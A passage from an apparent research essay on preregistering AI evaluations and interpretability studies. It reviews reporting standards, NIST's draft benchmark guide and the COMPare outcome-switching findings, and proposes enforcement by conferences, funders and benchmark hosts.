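Under the protocol, evaluators set their goals, design the test and submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. They record any changes they make after pilots and explain every departure from the plan in the final report. Carro and colleagues also let evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, but the adjusted part is then exploratory.

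*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. As a minimum, it asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they preregistered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Sharing a plan privately with a government institute is useful when publishing it would be dangerous. An interpretability team could do the same with a plan that includes secret test faults.

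Read literally, the standard lets a developer earn full credit by stating that it preregistered nothing. It also covers how developers interpret results, not how they choose tests, so a developer could decide in advance what it would conclude from each result and still choose tests its model was likely to do well on.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks for language models. It covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Deciding on the objective first makes it harder to justify a benchmark by its score. But the guidance is voluntary, and a reader cannot check an objective that evaluators recorded only privately.

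*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that gathers what people have reported about 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. One field is for a link to a preregistration, and the paper reports that it is filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. A single link would have rounded to 0.2%, so apparently none of the benchmarks had one.

This figure means that a reader who looks up a benchmark in the tool will find no plan to compare with the results. It does not prove that nobody preregistered, because the tool collects most of its information automatically but appears to depend on people volunteering preregistration links. Even if a benchmark had a link, it would not show whether a team that later used the benchmark had fixed its own plan.

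### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

Medical papers often depart from the researchers' plans even when those plans are public. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford took 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified beforehand. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

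The project sent the journals letters on 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, although all five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to explain such changes. The project could detect the switching because the trials were registered, but the journals' editors and reviewers had not stopped it.

An interpretability team could switch tasks in the same way, by registering 200 edits and reporting only the 140 for which its SAE had a suitable feature. This would be easier to catch than a switched medical outcome, because the team can number every edit. If it submits its plan and results as lists, a program can flag any edit that is missing or new.

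### Who could enforce a commitment?

Conferences could require any team that calls its work preregistered to link to the dated plan, and ask one reviewer to compare the plan with the paper. They could also require the team to list everything in the plan that the paper leaves out. This would take little effort, but organizers and reviewers usually see the work only at the end and never learn about the projects that researchers abandon.

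Funders are involved earlier. They could release money for a confirmatory study only after the team has registered its plan, and hold back the last payment until the team has reported every outcome, whether or not it publishes a paper. Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluation contracts could require their protocol. Funders have less influence over companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay for their own interpretability research.

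Benchmark hosts have the most direct control. A host could accept a plan and a finished tool, draw the test tasks at random, run the tool and publish every result. It would also know how many versions the team had submitted, which readers usually have to guess. The team could still try the tool privately on similar tasks, but it could not drop bad results from the official test. A host whose own method is in the comparison should let someone else draw the tasks.
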